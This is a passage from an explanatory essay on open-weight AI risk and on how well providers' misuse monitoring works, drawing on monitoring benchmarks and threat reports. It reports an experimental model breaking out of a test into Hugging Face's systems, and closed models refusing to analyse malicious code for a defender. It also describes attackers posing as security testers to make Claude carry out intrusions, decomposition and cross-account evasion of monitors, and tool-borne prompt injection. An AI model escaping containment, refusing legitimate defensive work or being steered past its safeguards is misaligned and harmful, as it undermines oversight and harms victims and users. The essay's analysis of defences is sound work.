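Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks Hall, "What's the alternative?" He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. This is good evidence that such models are useful and easy to get, but weaker evidence that they are used without monitoring, since people who reach a model through OpenRouter send their requests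 to a host.

Hall also describes a case in which closed models' safeguards hindered a defender. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. The refusals were false positives. Verified access might have prevented them, but Hugging Face had an incident to deal with and an open model was available.

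How capable the fallback is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models have historically lagged by around six months to a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, though GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were competitive on some tasks by July 2026. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimated that closed models led by about six months and said the lead had held steady for several years. Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The gap in the specific skill a misuser needs can be larger or smaller than the average gap across many benchmarks.

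With a gap of this size, the fallback works only for some releases. A new open model that matches existing ones gives few people anything they lacked. If a company published the weights of today's best closed model, however, s would be close to zero for anything that model can do that older open models can't. Misusers who lack the hardware for a large open model also still depend on a host. Rescorla accepts that closed models with guardrails make things somewhat harder for attackers, who at least have to supply their own computing power and settle for slightly worse results.

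The choice of baseline can even reverse the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for intimate images when they compared open models as a class with Photoshop and with closed models. They also expected people to keep misusing models that were already released, regardless of the safeguards on later ones. Compared with those earlier models, one more open image model of similar quality might add very little risk.

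Being "slightly behind" may also matter more for some dangers than for others. Astral Codex Ten suggests that developers of closed models could use a six-month lead to warn of a danger and prepare for it. That might be enough time to patch important software. But Anthropic's Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years to build even in the best case. He wants developers to test both open and closed models for such capabilities before release.

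## Evidence on how well provider monitoring works

Almost everyone who uses a closed model has a legitimate purpose, which makes misuse hard to find even with a good monitor. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The monitor would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions would be malicious. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the provider instead blocked every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate sessions to stop 90 malicious ones.

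Catching the other ten malicious sessions would barely change the share of alarms that are true. The false-positive rate affects it far more. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate sessions.

Few monitors are that precise, so providers combine several signals and review whole accounts. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged sessions would leave 81 malicious ones and about 100 legitimate ones, few enough for people to read. But two classifiers that read the same text will often make the same mistakes, so a second check works best when it uses evidence from outside the session.

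Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Each account got a risk score that adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because these components are added, not multiplied, an account that has produced working malware still scores high when nobody has identified a victim.

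### Seeing the whole conversation

To measure how many attacks a monitor misses, researchers need sessions they already know are attacks, so they mostly make their own. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. Some of the transcripts contain decomposition attacks. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, which is an attack on the user rather than misuse by the user. The tasks came from published datasets, and an open-weight model, Gemma 4, generated the agents' replies and the tools' output.

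The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and compared the share of harmful conversations each caught while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. On the decomposition attacks, Gemma caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations when it saw only the agent's current message and 95.6% when it saw the whole conversation so far. With the whole conversation, it also ranked a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a benign one about 96% of the time, compared with 90% with only the current message.

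These two monitors were given different instructions as well as different information. The first judged the agent's action, and the second judged the intent behind the user's requests. But a third monitor, which was given the whole conversation and judged only the action, caught 94.3%, so most of the gain seems to have come from access to the conversation history.

Allowing a 10% false-positive rate is very lenient, since it would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the example of a million sessions. With a 2% limit, five of the six main tests with Gemma had no usable threshold, because too many benign conversations received the highest possible score.

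The researchers also made matching versions of 548 of the harmful conversations, in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 15 and 57% of these versions, as did off-the-shelf safety classifiers. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never does anything harmful. The user still has a harmful goal, however, so this false-positive rate doesn't show how often the monitors flag innocent users. A provider might not want to block a conversation that the model was about to refuse anyway, but it might well want to know about the account.

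The timing results are more encouraging for prevention. In only 33 to 50% of harmful conversations did monitors that judged actions raise their first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparation such as drafting a phishing message, and at most 3% came too late. Early flags can stop an attack, but they also risk interrupting legitimate users who take similar first steps.

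The transcripts are fixed, so no attacker adapts to the monitor. The researchers caution that good results on them are not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary.

### Linking evidence across accounts

A user can also spread misuse over many conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it ranked a malicious user above a benign one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model judged requests one by one. A smaller, specially trained classifier improved only from 76% to 79%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell as harmless requests made up more of a malicious user's history. The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one identity.

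Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption and looked for hacking campaigns spread over several accounts. Their standard monitor was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that scored one session at a time. It caught essentially all misuse within a single session while wrongly flagging 5% of benign sessions, but only about 20% of misuse spread across accounts.

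They then built a cross-account monitor, which works in four steps:

1. The standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to place it in a group with similar requests from other accounts.
3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious entries.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or the group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the top entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

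Most requests never reach the fourth step, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers tested both monitors by mixing malicious sessions with a much larger number of benign ones, which were mostly recordings of coding agents and web assistants.

| Benign conversations per malicious one | Standard monitor: campaigns caught | Cross-account monitor: campaigns caught |
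|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0%, with 2.72% false positives | 81.1–87.2%, with 2.35–3.09% false positives |
| 100 | 55%, with 1.47% false positives | 65.8%, with 1.47% false positives |

A campaign counted as caught once the monitor refused one of its harmful requests, which may be why even the standard monitor did better here than in the first test. At the higher traffic level, a more sensitive setting of the cross-account monitor caught 85% of campaigns with 4.3% false positives, while the standard monitor had 9% false positives at the same catch rate. The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. Its slowest detections took around 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor.

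Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. In their table, the decline in both monitors' performance is clearer than any narrowing of the gap between them, which is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower traffic level and 11 at the higher one. Real traffic is probably much harder to monitor, because about one conversation in a hundred was malicious in their more difficult test, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing something in nearly 15,000 of every million benign conversations. At that rate, the monitor would be more useful for choosing accounts to investigate than for blocking requests.

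Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. They also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. This partly answers the worry that a jailbreak that fools a monitor once will fool it every time, since each reuse adds evidence if one company can see all the attempts. But the researchers say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

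### What providers caught, and when

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its members told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

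Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group had used Claude to extract data from at least one technology company, and it seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Over the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic mapped it, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers.

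Brown and colleagues say Anthropic discovered this campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", and does not say how long the campaign had been running. Monitoring caught the campaign too late to prevent the first intrusions, but probably cut it short. The warnings may have mattered more than the bans, since closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who already has working passwords.

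The campaign also shows why counting suspicious requests is not enough. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used more catalogued hacking techniques than the group's 30. The group stood out because it had built software to chain the techniques together with little human involvement.

Late detection allows more harm when attacks are fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals began stealing data in bulk from a software company within hours of first gaining access. In another, hackers whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

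One activist hacker spent a month running a campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Anyone reviewing those accounts would have seen the hacker's requests mixed in with the rightful owners'. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how long detection usually takes.

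On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI announced that it had banned two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but that much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own research.

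The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in the majority of cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that those reports gave information about campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles by the time OpenAI closed their accounts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

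A ban could not retract those articles or close the research centre. In the Russian case the main benefit was exposure, which OpenAI achieved by reading text that was not itself propaganda. If the operators had written their reports with a model on their own computers, OpenAI could not have read them.

None of these disclosures gives the total number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' sample would be 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had used Claude for malicious hacking during the year they studied, but less than 1% if 100,000 had. The sample also excludes some of the accounts Anthropic banned, because the researchers needed accounts with enough detail to analyse.

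Even trends are hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Providers also decide which cases to publish and have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. They could supply better evidence by having testers run known attacks from ordinary accounts, then publishing how many of the attacks their staff noticed and how quickly.

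### Which models malicious users choose

Closed providers' threat reports do not cover people who run open-weight models only on their own machines, so the reports cannot show what share of malicious users choose open-weight models over closed ones. They do show what some people will do to get access to a closed model and what some do when they don't have it.

Some people go to considerable trouble to get access to closed models. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which thieves collect API keys and sell them through brokers to resellers. One Russian-speaking hacker attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This suggests that freely available models were not a full substitute for everyone. But a stolen key also provides computing power at someone else's expense and makes the activity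 look like the owner's, so a thief may want one even if an open model would be good enough.

There is also evidence that malicious users substitute local models for closed ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation linked to Chinese law enforcement that apparently went ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. This is the clearest case in these reports of local models limiting what a closed provider's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI could still see the operation, presumably because someone involved also used ChatGPT.

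Many malicious users seem to combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that this was increasingly common among the groups it disrupted, and gives the example of a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI had exposed the operation a year earlier, but according to its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operation came back and its operators posted the videos on YouTube and elsewhere. OpenAI's follow-up, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, which leaves each provider with only part of the evidence.

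These reports rarely establish whether the other models were open or closed. For some tasks, the choice between an open and a closed model may depend on which open model a person can run. On ten hard hacking exercises that Brown and colleagues used, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself, while GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model from Z.AI, solved 90%. Someone able to run GLM-5 privately would have had little need for a monitored API on those exercises.
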